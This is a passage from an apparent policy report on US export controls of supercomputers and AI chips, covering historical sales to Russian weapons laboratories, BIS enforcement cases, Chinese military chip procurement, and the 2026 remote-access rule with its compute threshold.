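The new rule soon failed in a case where the definition was clear. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers, worth $650,000 according to the Arms Control Association, to the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. The institute, better known as Chelyabinsk-70, was one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. It said it would use the computers to model radioactive water pollution and the atmosphere, and to study the safety of nuclear power plants. In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought American supercomputers for the weapons laboratories, and he indicated that they would help confirm the reliability of the country's nuclear arsenal.

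According to RFE/RL, Silicon Graphics said it did not know the institute was Chelyabinsk-70 under a new name. Silicon Graphics (1997) said that it had relied on the declared uses and believed it needed no licence, but admitted errors of judgement in "not asking the right questions prior to the sale". The company later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and paid a $1 million criminal fine and a $182,000 civil penalty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

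IBM's Russian subsidiary had less excuse for selling computers to the other laboratory, Arzamas-16, in late 1996 and early 1997. It admitted "having reason to believe" that they would contribute to work on nuclear explosives, as the Acronym Institute records. Prosecutors said the subsidiary had known about the laboratory's nuclear explosives research when negotiations began in early 1995, according to a news report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). The court fined it $8.5 million, about four times its revenue from the sales. A Texas company re-exported computers to Arzamas-16 from Germany and paid a $40,000 fine, according to *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002).

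Two other American computer makers, IBM and Convex, asked the government first. In the autumn of 1995 they applied to sell computers to the same two laboratories for monitoring groundwater and air pollution, according to press reports that Johnson cites. Commerce eventually returned the applications, saying that it did not know enough about how the laboratories would use the machines. This blocked the exports without formally refusing them. The declared purposes were much like those that had satisfied Silicon Graphics. The Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers* pointed out that Silicon Graphics' machines arrived at almost the same time as the White House was turning down its competitors.

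The rule's wording covered these sales. A weapons laboratory was clearly a buyer of proliferation concern, and the older nuclear catch-all also applied. Because the computer rule covered the user as well as the use, officials did not have to show that the pollution research was a pretence. A published list giving the laboratory's old and new names would have helped Silicon Graphics. If the prosecutors were right, IBM's subsidiary already knew enough about its buyer not to need one.

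### Advance notice and visits

Computers had reached a military buyer in China as well as the Russian laboratories without licences, and Congress concluded that exporters might not know enough about their customers. In November 1997 it passed a law requiring companies to notify Commerce before selling any computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a supposedly civilian buyer in the third tier. Officials from several departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the company had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived in a third-tier country.

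GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices of proposed computer sales in just over 13 months. Officials allowed 828 of the sales to proceed without a licence and required applications for 101. They approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without action. In some of the returned cases, the exporter had switched to a computer just below the speed that required a licence.

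Nine of the proposed sales that drew objections were to buyers that had already received such computers without a licence. Commerce replied that these were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the proportion was small but thought the cases showed the new process could identify suspect buyers.

The notices also revealed disagreements about definitions. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications organisations because it believed the buyers had close ties to the armed forces and the computers could help with military command. The State Department objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds. Commerce disputed whether that was a permissible reason, since the instructions to reviewers mentioned only military and proliferation risks. A seller could hardly have settled these questions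 by investigating its customer further.

Commerce's visits had covered 104 of the 390 computers exported in the first year. It reported that all 104 checks were favourable, although another visit, not yet complete, had found that two machines might have gone to a military user. American officials had checked only one of the 191 computers exported to China.

Even when officials completed a visit, they mainly confirmed that the computer was where it should be. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing. An expert could find out by examining its internal records, but this would be expensive and intrusive. Some licences allowed the government to inspect logs or monitor the computer remotely, but Commerce officials said in 1998 that they no longer reviewed logs and did no remote monitoring, and that compliance was ultimately the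 exporter's responsibility. Officials who check AI chips today can similarly find the hardware without learning what it does.

### Two agreements about visits to China

China had refused checks on its territory because it believed they infringed its sovereignty. A non-binding arrangement in June 1998 allowed checks only on exports that met its terms, which excluded 105 computers that had already arrived. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate required for a check, because Commerce did not require exporters to obtain one until February 1999.

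The two governments signed a broader End Use Visit Understanding in 2004. The text is classified, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) reports that it set procedures for visits and raised the number that China would allow. Checks on chip-making equipment still remained limited. Between the 2002 and 2007 fiscal years, Commerce approved 1,466 licences to send such equipment and materials to China, and 903 of them required a check after shipment. Commerce did not let GAO publish how many of these checks it had carried out, arguing that disclosure would help potential violators.

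In June 2007, BIS introduced the validated end-user programme in the same rule that created the military end-use clause for China. The programme let selected Chinese companies receive specified goods without individual licences, so that officials could spend more time on buyers they knew less well. A company had to show that its work was exclusively civilian, keep records, and agree to let American officials visit. A committee from several departments had to approve each company unanimously, but could revoke its status by majority vote.

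BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. They accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed American exports to China in 2006, and three of them could receive chip-making equipment or materials. A factory can use such equipment as agreed and still sell the chips to an arms maker, so BIS wanted companies to have systems that could trace their customers' orders.

Even when companies were screened in advance, people still disputed whether they were civilian. *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (Export Law Blog, January 2008) reported that two companies' alleged military links had prompted questions from a member of Congress.

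Access was also uncertain. The same month BIS approved the five companies, China's commerce ministry prohibited Chinese organisations from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. Each company had promised BIS access, but BIS had no agreement with the Chinese government specific to the programme. In the meantime, it tried to use the 2004 understanding, which required the companies to obtain Chinese end-user statements. The programme's own rules did not mention these statements, and the extra paperwork led some suppliers to keep using ordinary licences. While the two governments negotiated, they postponed the one visit BIS had requested.

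American preparations were also incomplete. By September 2008 the departments had not agreed how to choose which companies to visit, and the US export control officer in Beijing had told GAO that she knew of no procedures for the visits. By June, only one of the three companies approved to receive chip-making equipment or materials had received any under the programme.

GAO recommended suspending the programme until an agreement and procedures were in place. Commerce objected that the 2004 understanding already covered all export control inspections in China, and that visits had to be tailored to each company. According to Burns (2008), BIS had earlier said that it had been able to make site checks in China and was only formalising the procedures. Even so, BIS had made visits a condition of the programme without securing the consent of the Chinese government, which could prevent them.

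### The case for letting trade continue

The Commerce Department defended the computer rule by arguing that the technology was changing quickly, widely available and hard to control. It also argued that many military tasks needed only slower computers, and that fast ones would not by themselves improve a country's arms industry. *U.S. Supercomputer Sale to Russia Raises Alarm in Congress* (Odessey, 1997) reported that William Reinsch, the under secretary responsible, told Congress in 1997 that the current generation of computers could match a supercomputer when linked together. If so, a strict limit on single machines would have burdened sellers but done little to stop a determined buyer.

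GAO was only partly persuaded. It found that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. When GAO asked for the research behind Commerce's view of military needs, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study. The Pentagon considered high-performance computing important to modern warfare.

The licensing record supports Commerce's defence better. In fiscal year 1995, before the rule changed, companies submitted 459 applications to export such computers and the government denied one. It may have stopped some others by returning the applications, as it did with those for the Russian laboratories, but most reviews ended in approval. After Congress required advance notice, 88 percent of the proposed sales still went ahead without a licence. A seller with an ordinary customer had to wait ten days, which seems a modest delay for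 a chance to catch another case like Chelyabinsk-70.

Rising computer speeds forced the government to raise the thresholds. In July 1999 it raised the civilian threshold to 12,300 MTOPS and announced that the military one would rise to 6,500 six months later, close to the 1996 civilian threshold. By August 2000 the threshold for countries like Russia and China was 28,000, according to GAO. The government issued the 2003 rule on microprocessors for the same reason.

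The civilian benefit of the McDonnell Douglas sale is less clear. The company had an airliner contract to protect, but the airliners soon stopped depending on the tools. After the contract changed, China bought half of the 40 aircraft ready-made from California. Aircraft deliveries had begun by August 1996, when most of the machine tools were still in crates.

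## How well have the clauses been enforced since 2020?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects far more in penalties than it did a few years ago, but hardly any of the money comes from cases that rest on the definitions of military use and military user. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in calendar year 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. In most published cases, either BIS had already named the buyer or the product needed a licence for the destination country regardless of how the buyer meant to use it.

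### What the penalties rested on

The annual report describes eleven settlements from the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It classifies them by type of offence, such as exporting without a required licence, so readers have to infer from each description why a licence was needed. Four settlements involved buyers on the Entity List, four involved goods for Russia and two involved goods for Iran. The last concerned false statements about the value of exports. None of the descriptions gives a military end use or end user as the reason for the licence requirement. The four Entity List cases account for about $102 million of the $108 million in civil penalties, including $95 million from Cadence.

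The goods for Russia included solder, industrial refiner plates and a business jet. BIS only had to show that they went to Russia without the necessary licence. The United States now requires licences for so much trade with Russia that a separate rule about military buyers probably adds little.

The large cases of 2026 were also based on dealings with named parties. In February BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for supplying a company on the Entity List. Peters, the official in charge of enforcement, calls this the legal maximum in the testimony *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) and cites a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies. In April a Californian manufacturer accepted a suspended penalty of $1.7 million for selling about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes to two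 listed Chinese companies through distributors, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). In June, according to Miller & Chevalier, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because sensors and software that it made with American technology had gone to Huawei.

Such cases often have a military connection, even when the charge concerns only a name on a list. Kharon (2026), a trade-risk research company, found that almost every case in BIS's enforcement surge in early 2026 involved SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, and the US government labelled it a Chinese military company in 2021. Even so, BIS says the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for exports to Entity List companies, mostly SMIC and Huawei. Some of the companies that BIS fined may therefore have sold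 goods without a licence that their competitors were licensed to sell.

Criminal prosecutions have mostly concerned products that plainly needed a licence, such as ammunition, which can be controlled without a subtle definition of military use. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. In August a judge in Brooklyn sentenced Manfred Gruber, an Italian arms dealer, to 18 months in prison over American ammunition that ended up in the war against Ukraine, according to the Justice Department's *Arms Dealer Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Export American Made Ammunition* (2026).

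BIS's own July 2024 collection of case examples fits this pattern. It groups the cases by type of control, and only six of the 37 entries for China and Russia come under "Military Controls" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). That heading is broader than the military end-use clause. Elsewhere in the collection, it includes FedEx's dispute with BIS over deliveries to parties on the Entity List. One of the Chinese entries concerns military-grade inflatable raiding boats. According to Mondaq's *BIS Releases New Edition of "Don't Let This Happen to You"*, the accused got the boats by giving an American company false information about the end use and end user.

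The case of Patriot 3, an American company that sold jet boots to Russia, may be the closest match to the clause. Crowell & Moring's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Fines Company $200,000* (2021) reports that BIS penalised the company for going ahead with the sale in September 2014 despite knowing of a violation. BIS had extended the clause to Russian military users that same year, and BIS files the case under military controls. But the $200,000 penalty was small and came almost seven years after the sale.

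BIS can also punish a company for lying about a military purpose. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.9 Million Penalty for Misrepresentations on Export Paperwork* describes a US subsidiary of a Vietnamese state-owned company that hid the defence purposes of some of its exports. BIS charged it with giving officials false information about end uses and end users. This charge is easier to prove because officials have the false statement on paper.

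### How the clause helped to expose Cadence

The largest penalty of 2025, against Cadence, was based on the Entity List, but the military end-use clause also contributed. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had sold or lent about $45 million worth of chip-design tools and technology to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes what the subsidiary's staff could have known. Their customer database listed an address at 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, while the university has a campus at 54 Deya Road. In May 2015, three months after BIS added the university to the Entity List, an employee warned colleagues to be careful about which name they used for the customer because the subject was "too sensitive".

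Cadence's sales staff had dealt with a military buyer for years before the company's lawyers in the United States found the warning signs in about September 2020. The lawyers found them because a change to the military end-use clause had prompted them to check customers more closely.

BIS nevertheless based its case on the Entity List. Nearly all the exports took place before the clause covered military users in China, so BIS could not have relied on that part. The Entity List also required less proof, because BIS did not have to show what anyone designed with the tools. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and the two settlements cost it a total of over $140 million, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million*. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) attributes the recent rise in penalties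 to BIS's greater use of its full definition of knowledge.

### American parts in Russian weapons

The clause has covered all American items for Russian military buyers since 2022, but BIS's list of convictions for the 2025 fiscal year shows that parts for weapons still reached Russia. A court sentenced Nikolay Goltsev to 40 months in prison over components that went to sanctioned organisations in Russia and are used in drones, guided missiles and other weapons. Three other people received sentences for helping to send oscilloscopes and spectrum analysers, which engineers use to test electronics.

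Manufacturers may be several steps away from such buyers. Integra Technologies sold about $6.7 million worth of transistors and related products to eight Russian end users through two distributors. Some of the products were on the Common High Priority List of goods that the United States and its allies think Russia most needs for its weapons. Integra agreed to pay $3.3 million, of which BIS suspended $1.5 million.

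Prosecutions are a poor measure of the total trade, because they cover only what investigators found and could prove. An American chip in the wreckage of a missile proves that Russia got the chip, but it may have left the United States before 2022, when a sale to a civilian distributor still needed no licence. To test the extended clause, an investigator would need chips known to have been made after the change, and ideally serial numbers or sales records to trace them. Even then, the investigator would not know how many chips Russia had tried and failed to buy, or what it paid for the ones it got.

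### Chinese military orders for AI chips

The best public evidence on China comes from the purchasing notices of its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). On 1 June 2026 The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) described an analysis by WireScreen, which collects data on Chinese companies. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 organisations involved in the trade. The records run from 2019 to 2025, and more than 540 of them name specific AI chip models, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100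 and A800.

The buyers included units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. These units are military users under almost any definition.

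A purchasing notice shows that a military body wanted a chip, but not that it received one. WireScreen announced that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, while the newspaper's headline says only that it "sought" them. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that more than two dozen Chinese companies and institutions that Nvidia describes as partners had tried to supply organisations affiliated with the military, and that some of their military contracts included Nvidia components. A contract is stronger evidence of delivery than a purchasing notice, but it does not show when Nvidia sold the components, and the supplier may have bought them before the controls applied.

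Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China's military does not rely on the company's chips. Procurement records cannot settle whether he is right. A few hundred requests over seven years could account for a large or small share of the military's computing power, and secret purchases would not appear in the records. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separately studied thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses procurement documents to argue for restrictions, but it also relies on what the military chose to publish.

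In the notices, military buyers named themselves and the chips they wanted, often through official channels. This weakens one common explanation for why use-based rules fail, which is that buyers hide their purpose. The main difficulty was connecting a particular sale to a particular military order, because the American manufacturer usually dealt with someone else, such as a distributor or server company, and the military order came later. Costello also found that military buyers increasingly used intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing power.

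### The dispute over the May 2026 guidance

The day before the newspaper's report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published guidance on a rule that applies regardless of military use. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country to which the United States generally refuses to export arms, even if the companies themselves are elsewhere. BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023.

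Some sellers were unsure whether the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of licence requirements for chips and some model weights, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule. According to FDD, BIS did not say whether the older requirement was still in force. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that the guidance responded to questions on this point.

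An anonymous source in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had passed through the gap, according to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026), which is based on Reuters reporting. This single estimate covers all Chinese-owned buyers, most of which may have been civilian.

BIS's spokesperson said that its guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023, which implies that unlicensed sales were illegal all along. FDD accepted that the sales were illicit and accused the Commerce Department of failing to stop them. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought they had been legal because BIS had never updated its regulations to say clearly what it was enforcing. According to Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, he welcomed the guidance for making such shipments "illegal again". Both critics saw BIS's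 decision to let data centres keep using chips received without a licence as an admission.

BIS has a reasonable argument that dropping the newer rule left the older one in force. But it did not formally remove the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, as part of its rule on data centres, so for about 18 months its published regulations included requirements it had said it would ignore. A seller prosecuted for a shipment in that period could plausibly complain that it lacked fair notice. Nvidia could not if its own account is right, because a company official said the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement in a letter.

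For a year, some exporters apparently did not know whether the headquarters test applied. Hidden intentions did not cause this failure, and a company's headquarters is much easier to establish than its military work. A drafter who replaced every judgement about use with an objective fact would still need to keep the published text up to date.

### Inspectors, money and advice

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. GAO counted 1,033 checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023. The number of enforcement positions rose from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024.

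The workload of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also grew. According to GAO, BIS added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023, compared with 185 in 2013, and processed 53 percent more licence applications. A BIS enforcement official said in a speech on the bureau's website that it had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, compared with more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021. Most of those exports presumably went to harmless buyers, but BIS can visit only a tiny fraction of the rest.

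Checks also depend on the host government. China has long restricted them, and BIS's annual total does not show how many were done there. An investigation in Singapore went further because the local authorities took part. BIS began looking into possible chip diversion there in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents inspected a site belonging to Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026, senior House Democrats asked the Commerce Department for records on whether anyone had halted the inquiry. That question remains under review.

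C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and that its owners may have ties to China. The group thinks its study almost certainly understates diversion, because it covers six months of government records and counts only chips named explicitly in those records.

GAO found weaknesses inside the government too. BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016. The departments that help it review licence applications could not easily see its reports on foreign buyers. Defense Department officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the departments had agreed on them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction. Licence conditions matter because they can expose violations, as one did with the misplaced machine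 tools in the McDonnell Douglas case.

Congress has begun to provide more money. Export enforcement received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and Peters told Congress in February 2026 that its resources were "spread thin". Miller & Chevalier reports a $44 million increase for 2026. Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* (2026) reports that BIS has asked for $450 million in total for 2027, nearly double its previous budget, and plans to add 290 enforcement agents. Peters also wants higher fines. The civil maximum is now about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, while the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation.

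Exporters may be getting less advice. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that government training and outreach have slowed. BIS says it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in the 2025 fiscal year, 4,755 more than the year before. Both could be true, since companies may ask more questions when they get less training. Sellers need such advice most when they have to identify military buyers themselves.

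### Is the clause failing, or working out of sight?

BIS has had a broad definition of military use since 2020, backed by large fines and a presumption of denial, but its important cases rest on names, destinations and product descriptions. These cases seem to support the sceptical argument that a clause on military use cannot work because nobody can see what a buyer intends. Meanwhile, Chinese military units have continued to ask for American chips by model number.

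The small number of cases is an unreliable measure of how often the clause has been broken or how many sales it has prevented. A prosecutor who can choose between proving that a buyer was on the Entity List and proving what it did with a chip will choose the list, even if the clause was also broken, so some violations of the clause are probably recorded as Entity List cases. The clause may also have prevented sales without leaving any public record, because a company that turns away a suspicious customer has no reason to announce it.

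Defenders of the clause can say that it raises a military buyer's costs and gives the government grounds to act once evidence appears. Cadence is their best example, although its lawyers acted more than five years after BIS had listed the university. Costello also supports their case by concluding that export controls caused "friction and shortages" for the Chinese military without ending its access, but he studied US controls as a whole. The specific controls on advanced chips may have caused most of the friction, and the military end-use clause very little.

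Export controls have not cut China's military off from American chips, but the clause has had at least one useful effect that penalty figures would not capture. I expect most of its value comes from making companies check their customers more carefully, though one documented case is weak evidence for that.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. Procurement notices could show whether military buyers had to repeat failed tenders, accept older chips or pay more after a rule changed. Comparing them with civilian buyers in China would help separate the effect of the military clause from that of the general chip controls. BIS could also publish the licence requirement behind each penalty and count the sales that companies reported abandoning because they suspected a military buyer.

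## Can a use-based rule govern the computing power behind AI?

In 2025 and 2026, BIS issued three measures on the computing power behind AI, and each depended less than the one before on how the computing would be used. The first depended on whether a model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The latest depends mostly on where a customer has its headquarters and how many chips it can use.

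A use-based rule is hard to apply to computing power because many steps separate the sale of a chip from any military use. A manufacturer sells chips to a server company, which sells servers to a data centre, which rents them by the hour to a customer, who trains a model that others may use months later. The same chips can also switch between civilian and military work within a day.

### Training a model for a forbidden purpose

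The first measure was a policy statement, which interprets existing rules without adding new ones. BIS published it on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS warned that a company might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that would use them to train models for customers headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A provider might also need a licence to start using chips it already had for such training, as might an American whose services supported the training. In each case, the requirement depended on knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence end use or user.

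The statement thus applied the strictest of the old catch-all clauses to AI. It did not cover ordinary military support, such as a model that helps mechanics maintain tanks. It covered training a model but not running a finished one, although the clause on military intelligence has no such limit.

A provider will rarely have the necessary knowledge. It knows enough if its customer is a missile institute, but only because of who the customer is. With most other customers, it would have to predict the uses of a general-purpose model that does not exist yet, and the customer may not know them either. The red flags that BIS issued on the same day include a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. That is a good reason to suspect that the chips are going elsewhere, but it is not evidence of what anyone will train on them.

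### H200 chips for Chinese buyers

In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to sell certain AI chips to China case by case, where it had generally refused them before. To qualify, a chip had to be below two performance limits and the parties had to meet a set of conditions. The best-known qualifying chip is Nvidia's H200, which was a generation behind the company's best at the time.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules, must be less than 21,000. The H200's is 15,832. The chip must also exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200's rate is 4,800. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

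The conditions require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. For any one product, the computing power a seller ships to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. The exporter also has to certify that the chips are not for military end uses or end users, and the Chinese buyer has to screen the people who will use them remotely.

The certification is harder to verify than a chip's speed or the number of chips shipped because it concerns what a buyer in China will do later. It also depends on the definitions in section 744.21. A chip that helps to design a missile is for a military end use. But if a Chinese company uses the chip to train a general model and an army later adapts that model to plan troop movements, it is much less clear that the chip was for a military end use. An exporter could therefore sign the certificate honestly and still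 contribute to the army's planning.

The duty to screen remote users responds to a real problem, since Costello found that Chinese military buyers were increasingly turning to firms that rent out computing power. But it requires a Chinese cloud company to refuse to serve its own country's armed forces to satisfy a foreign government, and the company may have strong reasons not to comply. American officials would also have trouble checking whether it had complied, because Chinese organisations need the commerce ministry's permission to host foreign export control investigators.

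### Section 744.24 and rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a customer in Beijing without a US licence, even if nobody could ship the same chips to Beijing.

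The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November and added section 744.24 to the EAR. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case.

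BIS still regulates the movement and use of the chip, and it has made serving a Chinese-headquartered company a restricted end use of that chip. This is less direct than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule. A chip that never leaves the United States therefore seems to be outside section 744.24, because selling it from Texas to Virginia is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country.

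The section also covers later changes, so a data centre that buys chips for European customers needs a licence when it takes on a large Chinese one. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the chips' present holder had no part in the original export. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because this control, unlike many US controls, does not exempt foreign products with a small share of American content.

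Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their next delivery of chips. That threat may worry a growing data centre more than a fine.

### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. To convert this into chips, start with the formula for TPP:

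TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and each addition separately. An H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these combined steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold by this figure gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide 757 H200s (11,984,824 TPP) without reaching the threshold, but not 758 (12,000,656 TPP). H200s usually come in servers of eight, so a data centre would reach the threshold with its 95th server. The B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so 334 chips would be enough.

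DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published figures that show what this amount of computing power can do. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model describes a training run on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips that took about 2.79 million chip-hours. The H800 has the same rated speed as the H200, so the cluster had about 32 million TPP, well over the new threshold. But 757 chips could have supplied the same number of chip-hours in about five months. The chip-hour total excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and V3 is now far behind the best models. The threshold would hinder a company trying to train a leading model abroad much more than one willing to train a V3-class model slowly.

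TPP measures computing speed, not total work. On a literal reading, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H200s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 757 all year does not, although the second gets nearly 140 times as many chip-hours. A cap on chip-hours would track the size of a training run better, but a data centre can apply a cap on speed more easily in advance, because it knows how many chips it is assigning and may not know how long the customer will keep them.

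It is also unclear whose use counts towards the total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". A data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 100 H200s each without a licence if each customer has its own allowance, but would need one if their use is added together.

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the threshold by dividing one large cluster between two buildings. But a customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. No provider would exceed the threshold, and each might not know about the others.

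Splitting the work among separate companies makes training slow and awkward, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. Answering users' questions with a finished model is easier to split, because each site can hold its own copy. This may be why SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them abroad, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and running of advanced models, but the threshold is better suited to preventing training.

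### Headquarters in place of purpose

BIS justifies the rule on military grounds, arguing in the preamble that computing power on this scale can produce models that help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. To apply the rule, a seller has to know where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered and how much computing power the data centre will give them. The seller's test does not include any of the purposes BIS cites.

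The Chinese university laboratory that wanted a workstation might instead rent chips in Norway. If it rents 16 H200s to calibrate the sensors of military drones, it uses about 253,000 TPP, and section 744.24 does not apply. The main military clause probably does not apply either, because the chips are going to Norway, not China. If the laboratory rents 800 H200s to analyse hospital scans, the data centre's supplier needs a licence even though the work is civilian, assuming that the rule treats a university as a company.

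BIS can reasonably answer that the most dangerous models need a lot of computing power, and that a seller can more easily find out where a customer is headquartered than what it secretly plans to do. BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension" of existing controls, since sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it says the rule aligns controls on remote access with those on physical shipment.

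Ownership can also be hard to trace. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the countries concerned. A start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent may no longer meet the test, even if its engineers and their work stay the same.

The rule also adds a control based on destination rather than use or customer. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS also threatens governments that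 tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system, so it is trying to enlist governments as well as sellers.

The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed AI chips among most of the world's countries and set different terms of sale for different groups of them. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal removed several licence exceptions and the control-list entry for AI model weights. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of a related rule that brings some foreign-made chips under American jurisdiction because they depend on American technology.

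### Reactions to the November rule

The rule has support in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement is compatible with the January rule only because the H200 is no longer among the most advanced chips.

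Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that Beijing had already criticised BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The November rule goes much further, because it restricts chips that no Chinese company owns or holds.

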